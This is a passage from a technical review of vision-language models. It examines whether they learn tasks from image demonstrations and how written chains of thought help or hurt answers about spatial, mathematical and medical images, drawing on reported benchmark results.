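Here x is the grid and m marks the hole. A decoder then turns the codes into pixels. This fits the definition of in-context learning used for text. But the grid has a fixed size, so each extra example makes all the pictures smaller.

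The method worked only with suitable training data. Bar and colleagues collected 88,645 figures from computer vision papers, which often show photographs next to their masks, outlines or recoloured versions. Such figures are a visual counterpart to web pages with lists of solved examples. The researchers scored each mask by dividing the area where it overlapped the correct mask by the total area the two covered. Averaged over the four parts of the test set, the model scored 27.2% when trained on the figures and 5.3% when trained on ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs. Copying the example's mask scored 14.9%.

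*Images Speak in Images* (2022) introduced Painter, which also represents the task and the answer as images. Painter was trained to restore hidden parts of input and output images joined in pairs. At test time, one such pair indicates the task. Painter was competitive with specialised models on seven vision tasks. In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (2023), Bai, Geng and colleagues used sequences instead of grids. They arranged images, videos and annotated pictures into "visual sentences" totalling 420 billion tokens, and trained a model to predict the next token without language data. Users can give the model many different tasks through visual prompts.

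The format of in-context learning can therefore transfer to images with no words in the prompt, the answer or the training data. It is less clear whether these models learn tasks from the prompt. Figures in vision papers contain many masks and outlines, and Painter's training pairs came from the kinds of task it later performed. The models may only have used the example to identify which familiar task to do, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

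### Which tasks can test learning

A photograph of a bus with the question "What colour is it?" needs no demonstrations, because the picture and the question determine the answer. But if a picture shows "2 ? 7", the answer could be 9, −5 or 14, depending on whether the question mark means addition, subtraction or multiplication. If a demonstration shows "1 ? 3" with the answer 4, the question mark must mean addition, because subtraction would give −2 and multiplication 3.

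Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, sort tasks by whether they require demonstrations. Captioning and ordinary visual questions are well defined without them, but a model needs demonstrations to work out an unknown operator or learn an invented name.

If demonstrations improve a model's performance on a well-defined task, the model may have learned only how long the answer should be or which words the grader accepts, and nothing about images. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) gives an example from VizWiz, where the official answer to some questions is "Unanswerable". A model that writes "I don't know" gets no credit for these questions, but it can learn the expected word from the demonstrations.

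The researchers tested this explanation on six models, using two visual question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset. Demonstrations improved the results slightly under the usual scoring. But when a language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning and rated the quality of the captions, zero-shot scores rose and almost all of the benefit of demonstrations disappeared. On text tasks, vision-language models often improved substantially with demonstrations, as did the language models they were built on. The vision-language models could therefore learn from a prompt, but captioning and ordinary visual questions required little of that ability.

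A task that depends on its demonstrations gives a much cleaner result. Without them, a model can only guess, so any accuracy above chance must come from the prompt. VL-ICL Bench consists of ten tasks chosen to test learning of this kind, including these:

- Name an object after seeing labelled examples with invented names.
- Work out what an unknown operator means and apply it to new numbers.
- Decide whether two images have a relation that only the examples reveal.
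- Draw "perpo dogs" after examples in which "perpo" means two.

Four of the ten tasks require the model to produce an image. Most of the tasks also have a version that replaces the images with text, to show how much difficulty the images add. No model did well on every task, and some were close to chance on several. The models, which included GPT-4V, date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the design of the tasks is still useful.

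Even these tasks don't isolate learning completely. A model that misreads a 7 as a 1 will fail even if it has found the right rule. A model can also succeed without learning much. If it already recognises dogs, it only has to learn that "dax" means dog, much as GPT-3 could learn arbitrary labels for a distinction it already knew. For some of the benchmark's tasks, such as counting the red objects in a scene, an exact enough instruction could replace the demonstrations.

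### Evidence that the pictures in demonstrations hardly matter

The most direct way to test whether a model uses the pictures in its demonstrations is to take them away. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, did this with models of the Flamingo type on three sets of visual questions and one of captions. They also changed the text:

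| Change to the prompt | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Remove the demonstration images or make them blank | Hardly any |
| Remove the image in the query | Up to 50% lower on questions, nearly 100% lower on captions |
| Swap in an answer that the same question had for a different image | Small |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Large |
| Replace the answers with random English words | Performance falls to almost zero |

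If a demonstration pairs a picture of three books with the answer "five", the answer is wrong but still shows that the question calls for a number. Random labels in text demonstrations did little harm for a similar reason.

Chen and colleagues trace part of the result to Flamingo's design. In its cross-attention layers, each piece of text can attend directly only to the image just before it. The final question therefore attends directly to the query image, and earlier images can affect it only through the text of their demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues hid the demonstration images, the model's last-layer vectors stayed about 90% similar. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because they saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which doesn't have it. Flamingo had also done worse when Alayrac and colleagues let text attend directly to all earlier images.

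Images did help with choosing demonstrations. Performance improved when the researchers picked demonstrations whose images resembled the query image, and most of the improvement remained after they deleted the demonstration images. For a photograph of a dinner table, this method finds other questions about food, and their text is helpful by itself.

Dos Santos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image captioning. Most of their seven models did about as well with black demonstration images as with the real ones. When the images were removed, the LLaVA models and one of two versions of InstructBLIP did better than with the real images. The version of Idefics2 without instruction tuning did much worse when given a few captions without images, perhaps because it was trained on alternating images and text. In prompts with five demonstrations, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave almost no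 attention to the demonstration images.

The researchers chose demonstrations with images similar to the query image. A caption for a similar image is often close to the right answer, so a model could reuse its words with little need for the image paired with it. Although the experiment is therefore good at detecting reliance on text, it is a poor test of whether a model can learn from images when it has to.

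Huang and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 on TextVQA and OK-VQA, taking the examples either from the same benchmark or from the other one. If examples teach a model to answer visual questions better, those from the other benchmark should help too. OpenFlamingo improved steadily with more examples from the same benchmark. Examples from the other benchmark usually helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The models sometimes copied an answer from an example, and sometimes gave a correct two-word answer when the grader accepted only one word.

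They then moved to newer models and put worked reasoning into some of the demonstrations. The following table compares zero-shot accuracy with the best result from one, two, four or eight demonstrations, in per cent:

| Model | Benchmark | Zero-shot | Best few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | M³CoT (questions with several steps) | 70.2 | 70.0 |
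| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | M³CoT | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | M³CoT | 71.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | OK-VQA | 20.1 | 44.0 |

The demonstrations often failed to help, even though choosing the best of four results favours them. Llama's large gain on OK-VQA probably reflects the form of its answers, since the benchmark scores them by comparing strings of text. Llama did not gain on A-OKVQA, where a language model judged the answers. Adding correct explanations to the demonstrations changed the accuracy of one reasoning model, VL-Rethinker-7B, by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

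For reasoning models, the form of the demonstrations mattered more than their quality. LLaVA-CoT scored 56.3% on M³CoT with no demonstrations and 42.3% with eight that contained only answers. Including reasoning in the demonstrations raised its score to 51.0%, which was still lower than with no demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues' experiments show that a few solved examples rarely improve a vision-language model's answers to questions that are well defined without the examples. All their benchmarks contain questions of this kind, so the results don't support their broader conclusion that these models "still lack true" in-context learning with images.

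### The three-legged peacock

The strongest reply to the sceptics uses images in which the usual answer is wrong. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show a model a realistic picture of a peacock with three legs and ask how many legs it has. The model answers "2". It may be unable to count the legs, or it may recognise a peacock and rely on its prior that birds have two. Demonstrations can help distinguish these explanations. If examples such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot lead the model to answer "3", it was already able to count the legs.

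Images like this are called counterfactual because they contradict what is usually true. They make a good test of visual grounding. On a photograph of a normal peacock, a model gives the same answer whether it looks at the legs or only recognises the species, so a correct answer doesn't show that it looked at the legs.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of demonstrations as a shift between strategies:

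p(A | I, Q, D) = Σ over strategies s of p(A | I, Q, s) × p(s | I, Q, D)

Here I is the image, Q the question, A the answer and D the set of demonstrations. The simplest case has two strategies, one based on the prior and one grounded in the image. The formula closely resembles the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, with strategies in place of concepts.

Suppose the prior-based strategy always answers "2", while the grounded strategy counts correctly 90% of the time. Without demonstrations, the model gives the grounded strategy a weight of 0.3, and with demonstrations it gives it 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they show what to expect:

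- *Three-legged peacock:* the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- *Normal peacock:* it falls from 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, because counting is slightly less reliable than the prior.
- *Three-legged peacock, with a model that counts correctly only 40% of the time:* it rises only from 0.12 to 0.32.

Demonstrations should therefore help a lot on counterfactual images and hardly at all on ordinary ones. They should help less when the underlying skill is weak. If they conveyed only the answer format, they should help about equally on both types of image.

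To test this, the researchers built 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual images. The tasks were to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, tell which way an object faces and describe where one object is relative to another. An image model made or edited all the pictures, including the ordinary ones, so that editing marks wouldn't reveal which were counterfactual. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer. The demonstrations covered the possible answers as evenly as the numbers allowed, so a model couldn't do well by repeating the most common answer.

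With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones, while Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 and lost 1.6. The results for counting legs closely match the worked example. The 32B model gained 32.6 points on counterfactual images and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, while the 235B model gained 29.4 and lost 6.3. Demonstrations helped even when the question began with a misleading reminder, such as that dogs typically have four legs, raising the 32B model's overall counting accuracy from 28.9% to 51.0%.

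The direction task is weaker evidence. All its counterfactual images show objects facing up or down, and none of its ordinary images do. The demonstrations may have helped with these unusual directions in general, regardless of which direction the model associated with a particular object.

Wang and colleagues also report gains in five model families at around 30 billion weights, from 9.7 to 30.3 points across ordinary and counterfactual images together. But these overall figures don't all agree with the paper's own results for each task. The last column below averages the gains on the five tasks, weighted by the number of images:

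| Model | Reported overall gain | Range over the five tasks | Average from the task results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 3.0 to 20.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 11.5 | −0.8 to 34.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | −1.2 to 4.4 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 0.6 to 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 6.5 to 44.5 | 19.6 |

The overall averages for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 are larger than every task result that goes into them, so they can't be right if the task results are. The task results support a clear gain in three families and a small one in the other two.

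### What the demonstrations changed

Wang and colleagues also replaced the demonstration images with blank ones, and found the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had found. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL 32B, in per cent:

| Task | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 16 with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 |

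The text alone made the results slightly worse than no demonstrations at all. Demonstrations of an unrelated skill also did little for counting legs. Naming the colours of animals raised accuracy only to 34.6%, and naming the shapes of traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%. But demonstrations of counting simple shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half the gain from leg-counting demonstrations. Those examples contained no animals, so they probably helped by making the model count.

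The researchers then looked for the two strategies inside the network. They used a method that assigns approximate words to image tokens to separate tokens that matched "peacock" from those that matched "leg". With 16 demonstrations, the model attended less to the peacock tokens and more to the leg tokens. Attention alone doesn't prove that tokens affected the answer, so the researchers also blocked some tokens. Without any demonstrations, blocking tokens that identified the animal raised counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of other tokens lowered it to 28.2%. This is good evidence that recognising the animal caused many of the errors.

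Small models used the demonstrations much less. Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B gained less overall, and their gains were less concentrated on counterfactual images. In a simpler set of tasks, shuffling the answers among 32 demonstrations lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% in the 235B model but only from 63.7% to 63.4% in the 2B model. The 2B model had apparently made little use of which answer went with which picture. In text, too, larger models were more likely to follow labels that contradicted their priors.

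Some small models got much worse with normal demonstrations. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without demonstrations and 23.3% with 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may be responsible. That seems doubtful here, because 16 images of this size would take only about 4,100 tokens at the rate Qwen3-VL uses.

Demonstrations also did little when the model lacked the skill. Even when sixteen solved examples made a model count, it still wasn't good at counting. The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere, the gains were erratic, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15.

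### How far the evidence conflicts

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dos Santos and colleagues studied only models with up to 9 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues also found little benefit in models of that size. Huang and colleagues included a model with 72 billion weights, but their questions were mostly about ordinary images, on which large models also gained almost nothing in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

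The tests with blank images disagree more directly, but they used different tasks. A caption or an answer about food can help with a similar photograph even if its own picture is missing, but an example with a blank square and the answer "3" doesn't show whether to count legs or recall a fact about the species. The newer models may also be better at using several images, but neither study compared old and new models on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the model.

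In Wang and colleagues' main result, the examples made the model use a skill it already had, which is closer to recognising a task than to learning one. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" is well defined without demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that models learn new tasks from pictures.

Another part of their study comes closer to a test of learning. They asked questions such as "How many target shapes are there?" about scenes that contained circles and other shapes. Only the demonstrations revealed that the targets were the circles. Accuracy with 0 and 16 demonstrations, in per cent, was as follows:

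| Task | What the demonstrations reveal | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Count the circles | 32.5 → 35.6 | 43.8 → 71.9 | 23.8 → 72.4 |
| Colour | The target is the circle | 50.8 → 63.4 | 52.5 → 84.5 | 54.2 → 81.2 |
| Shape | The target is the red object | 55.8 → 68.2 | 61.7 → 64.2 | 67.9 → 81.1 |
| Position | Red circle relative to blue triangle | 24.2 → 23.8 | 25.0 → 38.0 | 33.3 → 45.6 |

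The larger models clearly learned something from the pictures here, which contradicts the claim that vision-language models can't do so. But the learning was unreliable. Qwen3-VL 32B hardly improved on shapes, and its results typically varied by 17 to 20 points depending on the demonstrations. The rules were also simple enough that each could be stated in a short sentence.

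## Reasoning in words about an image

Suppose a vision-language model reasons in words about an image v. If q is the question, z the written steps and y the answer, then

p(z, y | v, q) = p(z | v, q) × p(y | v, q, z)

When a model reasons in words about an image, its steps describe the picture as well as break up the problem, and it bases its answer on both the steps and the image. The answer can therefore be wrong because the model relied too much or too little on its own words, and researchers have found evidence of both.

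### The first rationales about pictures

*Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a benchmark of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions that combine text and pictures. The questions come with written lectures and explanations, which can serve as examples of a chain of thought. Generating an explanation as well as an answer raised accuracy by 1.2 points in GPT-3 with a few demonstrations, and by 4.0 points in UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned question-answering model. Both gains were much smaller than the 31 points that the largest GPT-3 model gained on GSM8K.

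GPT-3 couldn't see the pictures. When the researchers put the reference explanations into its prompt, its accuracy rose by 19.0 points. Good explanations helped far more than the ones GPT-3 could write, although a reference explanation may also nearly state the answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, brought the image into the reasoning. Their method, Multimodal-CoT, has two stages:

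1. The model reads the question and the image and writes a rationale, which is another name for the chain of thought.
2. It reads the question, the image and the rationale and gives the answer.

Suppose a model has to determine whether two magnets in a picture attract each other. Without the picture, it can correctly state that opposite poles attract, but it has to guess which poles face each other. Such invented details are called hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues found that their method reduced hallucination and made training converge faster. Their model set a new record on ScienceQA with fewer than one billion weights. Because they trained it for this purpose, the result doesn't show what happens when a user asks an ordinary vision-language model to think step by step.

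### Gains and losses by task

The broadest test of that is by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*. They compared direct answers with chains of thought on 12 tasks, using 14 models without special training in reasoning. The average changes were largest on these six:

| Task | Change with a chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with diagrams | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
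| University-level science | +2.9 |
| Everyday knowledge about a picture | −3.3 |
| Locating an object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

The paper calls the task of locating an object "visual grounding". The model has to give the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase describes, such as "man in back".

One of the mathematics problems shows four angles on a straight line, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the wrong value for x, 168. With a chain of thought, it wrote that the angles add up to 180 degrees, simplified the equation to 15x/12 = 180 and found the correct answer, 144. Once the model has read the labels, only algebra remains, so the steps help for the same reason they do in a text problem.

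Counting can't be split into easier steps in this way. Asked how many items a picture contained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four more vehicles, and concluded that there were seven, when there were nine. The list made the addition trivial, but the difficulty was finding every object, and no later step would reveal the two that the model had missed. Locating an object poses a similar problem, because a phrase such as "on the right side" is much less precise than the coordinates the model has to give.

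More surprisingly, reasoning in words also succeeds on questions about several images. Jin and colleagues observed that models tend to describe each image first and then compare the descriptions, which works if the relevant differences are easy to put into words.

Chain-of-thought prompting often improved larger models' performance on logic and algorithmic puzzles but often worsened that of smaller models. The same was true of arithmetic in the early experiments on text.

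Most of the tasks had 200 questions, and each model answered them once, with some randomness in its output. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error for one model is about 3.5 percentage points. Averaging over 14 models reduces this error, but by less than if each model had answered different questions. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact size of any one gain or loss.

Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, called probes, to find the hardest part of the reasoning. Visual probes require the image, for instance to decide whether two triangles are similar, while textual probes need only words or numbers, for instance to solve an equation. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 filtered them. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes were correct.

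Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones. Accuracy on the visual probes also better predicted accuracy on the full problems. This second result is weaker evidence, because if most models do well on the textual probes, those scores vary too little to predict much.

One of the logic puzzles shows how a visual step can spoil a chain of thought. A hexagon contains the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and a question mark. The correct answer is 3, which lets the numbers form pairs that add up to 10. GPT-4o gave this answer when it responded directly. When it used chain of thought, it first paired the wrong numbers, 6 with 1 and 4 with 9. It added them correctly to get 7 and 13 but found no pattern, and after several more attempts it settled on 8.

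### Spatial questions

Questions about positions, depth and directions depend heavily on such visual steps. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 21 models on 13 benchmarks of this kind. They ran each model with a basic prompt and again with an added instruction to write out its thinking. These are the changes in average accuracy for 13 of the models:

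| Model | Change with a chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | −3.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −2.57 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −1.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.58 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.23 |
| GPT-5 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.50 |

Kancheti and colleagues state that chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy by an average of 3%, but the eight open models lost an average of 2.3 points. All eight lost accuracy, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear for them, but the effect is small. The five GPT models lost an average of only 0.2 points, so "degrades" is too strong a word for them.

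Results also varied by benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost accuracy on 11 of the 13 and gained on two. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.7 points on questions about depth and distance in CV-Bench to a gain of 1.7 points on 3DSRBench, which also tests three-dimensional relations.

The basic prompt is only a statement that the assistant solves the user's question. It doesn't forbid written steps, so the experiment isn't a strict comparison with direct answering. The problem is greater with the GPT-5 models, which normally reason before they reply, so in their case the experiment may measure only what an extra instruction adds to that reasoning.

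Kancheti and colleagues suggest that the GPT models lose less because their chains are concise. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per answer, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600, often with repetitions and phrases like "let me reconsider". But OpenAI doesn't show its reasoning models' full reasoning, so the 350 characters may be only the visible part.

The other eight models in the study are reasoning models that different groups built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself scored 62.7% with the basic prompt, and seven of the eight did worse than that with their own chain-of-thought prompts, including two trained specifically for spatial reasoning. Six of them improved by 0.1 to 1.8 points when the researchers left out the instruction to reason. GThinker fell from 62.5% to 39.4% without the instruction, because it still wrote a chain of thought,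 but a malformed one.

Jin and colleagues likewise found that five open reasoning models were only slightly better overall than the models they were built from. The researchers suspect the developers had trained them too narrowly on mathematics. Google's commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved much more, gaining 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. So training can make visual chains of thought more useful, but training on problems with easily checked answers doesn't always do so.

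### Questions about a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues also tested whether models describe things that are not in the image. They replaced each picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the only correct answer. For a question about whether a cave was above or below some trees, ViGoRL, one of the spatial reasoning models, placed the cave entrance at the bottom of the image, gave coordinates for it and answered "below".

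Ordinary models also chose the correct option less often when they wrote out steps. The last column repeats their change in accuracy on the real images:

| Model | Correct abstentions, basic prompt | Correct abstentions, chain of thought | Change on real images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 43.4% | −3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 85.5% | 32.7% | −1.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 50.6% | −0.6 |

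Of the eight reasoning models, the best abstained in 47.7% of cases and the worst in 5.6%.

This is strong evidence that an instruction to reason makes these models more willing to describe things that aren't there. A chain of thought usually ends in a definite answer, so the instruction may suggest that the question has one. Kancheti and colleagues also conclude that these inventions cause the losses on spatial benchmarks. The table gives little support for this, since LLaVA-1.6 had by far the largest fall in abstentions but lost only 1.2 points on real images. Three models are too few to rule out a connection, but a model that invents objects in a grey square may still describe a clear photograph correctly.

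In a simpler version of the test, with no option to abstain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same as random guessing on the grey images, with or without a chain of thought. Most of the reasoning models did somewhat better, scoring up to 44.5% compared with 38.8% for guessing. The grey images contained no useful information, so these models must have used clues in the wording of the questions and answers. Vision-G1, the only reasoning model to beat the original on real images, also scored highest on grey ones, so part of its advantage may come from such clues.

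### Medical images

The losses are larger on medical images. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared direct answers with chains of thought in seven models on five benchmarks of questions about scans, tissue samples and other medical pictures. Average accuracy, in per cent, was lower with a chain in every model:

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
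| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 46.2 |

The two models with medical training lost the most, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues propose that the models have trouble detecting the relevant details. A faint shadow on a scan is hard to recognise and describe, and once a model describes it wrongly, the later steps build on the mistake.

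They tested this by giving the models help with the picture. SLAKE, one of the benchmarks, comes with boxes that mark the relevant region of each image. The researchers put the coordinates of these boxes into the prompt, along with a description from a stronger model. Accuracy on SLAKE, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model | Direct, no help | Chain, no help | Direct, with both aids | Chain, with both aids |
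|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

With the aids, chains no longer lowered accuracy in three of the four models. They were better by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. The description may also have contained the answer to some questions, leaving the models little to see or reason about. But wrong boxes and descriptions made the chains much less accurate, so the models did use this information.

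The form of the answers may explain part of the original loss. For direct answering, models were told to give "a single word or phrase", which suits the short reference answers in these benchmarks. For chain-of-thought, they were told only to put a final answer in a box. This difference could matter most for models with specialised training, such as Hulu-Med, which may have learned to answer in a fixed style.

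When Wu and colleagues blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with a chain of thought than without one. Removing the image or making it black also reduced accuracy more with a chain. These results can be reconciled with the tests on grey images, where chains made models rely on invented details. Without an option to abstain, a model can still score points by guessing the most likely answer, and models seem to do this better when they answer directly. A chain that invents specific findings can lead the model away from that guess. Neither test shows how much the model uses a clear image.

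The same study found that chains of thought improved Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, including CV-Bench and BLINK, where Kancheti and colleagues found losses for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two studies used different models and prompts, so a loss with one model may not carry over to the next generation, even on the same benchmark. The most recent commercial models in any of these comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models, are at least a generation older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

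### Whether long reasoning makes models neglect the image

A common explanation for the losses is that a model attends less to the picture as its chain gets longer. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this "visual forgetting". They interrupted three reasoning models at different points in their chains and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the chain, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend strongly on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak.

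The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. Many of the perception errors disappeared if the model stopped earlier. Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if the model was right at *any* earlier stopping point, and they acknowledge that this measure is loose. With four answer options, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The model's early answers aren't independent guesses, but some of them will still be right by luck.

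As Vision-R1 wrote out its reasoning, its attention to image tokens fell sharply, eventually to almost nothing. Jin and colleagues saw the same trend in other models. They also divided each chain of reasoning into ten parts and used GPT-4.1 to find two kinds of doubt. Doubts about the reasoning, such as "my earlier assumption might be wrong", were most common in the middle of the chain, while doubts about what the image showed became steadily rarer. When the researchers covered essential parts of the images with mosaics, both kinds of doubt became more common, but the models still seldom declined to answer.

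Tian and colleagues tested their explanation by reinserting the image at four points in the chain. Attention to the image jumped each time, and final accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" helped less.

They then trained a model to stay accurate about the picture while it reasoned. During training, the method stops each chain at 20 random points and asks the model whether a statement about the image is true. The reward R for a chain is

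R = R_acc + R_fmt + 0.1 × R_perc

where R_acc rewards a correct final answer, R_fmt the right format and R_perc correct judgements about the image. The last term counts only if the final answer is correct, so the model can't earn it with a chain that is short but useless. Later checks have more weight: a check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The trained model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for the best earlier open models of about the same size. The larger gain on the general benchmarks fits the explanation, although the earlier models also differed in their training data.

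Falling attention doesn't have to be harmful, however. If a model has already written "three green circles", it may not need the picture to answer how many there are. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, examined this by cutting off access to the image at chosen moments. From then on, new tokens could not attend to the image tokens, but everything the model had already computed stayed in place. The effect is

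loss = accuracy with access − accuracy without access

When Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered directly, it needed access to the image only while processing the question. Cutting off access after that made no difference, so the model must already have stored enough visual information in other tokens. It needed the image for longer when it wrote a chain of thought. On artificial scenes with coloured shapes, cutting off access 32 tokens into the chain caused about two thirds of the performance loss from cutting it off at the start, and cutting it off after 64 tokens caused only a small loss. On a set of counting questions about photographs, cutting off access after 32 tokens caused no loss.

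The effect of removing the image depended on whether the text already contained the facts that the question required. When the prompt listed the colour, shape and position of every object, removing the image no longer reduced the model's accuracy. It still did when a similar list left out the colours.

Osaka and colleagues then let the model write the facts itself. A first question asked which quarter of the scene contained a particular object, such as the only yellow star. A second asked how many objects of a certain colour were in that quarter, so the answer to the first was not enough. The researchers cut access at one of two moments:

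- *Just before the model named the first relevant colour*, accuracy fell.
- *Just after it had stated all the facts it needed*, they observed no overall loss.

They also replaced the stored image vectors with those of an altered scene, in which different colours gave a different count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count if it was done before the model had stated the colours, but not afterwards.

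These results weaken the argument from attention. In a long chain, attention to the image could fall because the model has already written down what it needs. But the last experiment suggests how errors can persist. Once the colours were written down, an image that contradicted them no longer changed the answer, so if the model had written a wrong colour, the correct image might not have helped. Inserting the image again, as Tian and colleagues did, could then work by giving the model another chance to detect the error.

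Some visual information must reach the answer through the network's internal vectors, as well as through the written text. In another experiment, the model continued from the same 64 tokens under two conditions. When it had been able to use the image while processing the question, cutting off access to the image after those tokens lowered accuracy from 87% to 81%. When it hadn't, accuracy fell from 80% to 66%.

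The comparison before and after the model states the colours covers only one model and artificial scenes. Once a model has stated all the facts, it may also have settled on an answer, which would be a different reason for its insensitivity to the image.

### Answers that ignore the rationale

Other experiments found almost the opposite problem. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, had Google's Gemma 3 write a rationale and then answer a question from GQA, a benchmark about everyday photographs. In some cases, they swapped the rationale for one about a different picture and question. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

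| Input for the answer | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Image and the right rationale | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| Image and an unrelated rationale | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Right rationale, no image | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| Unrelated rationale, no image | 7.4 | 16.2 |

The models relied heavily on the rationale when they had no image, but with the image present, it made practically no difference whether the rationale was about the right picture. In Gemma 3 12B, the image tokens also contributed much more to the answer than the rationale did.

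The results for the 12B model also show that a chain can lower accuracy for reasons other than its content. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with either the right rationale or the unrelated one. One cause may be the strict form of the answers. When asked where a fire hydrant was, the model answered "foreground" without a rationale and "lower-left corner" with one. Both answers were reasonable for the photograph, but the expected answer was "grass".

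The disagreement with Tian and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Most GQA questions need only one look at the photograph, so a model loses little by ignoring its own description. In a long geometry problem, the model has to use results from its written steps that the image doesn't show. The GQA rationales were also short, while visual forgetting appears in long chains. Osaka and colleagues' scenes fall between these two cases because the question was simple but required several facts.

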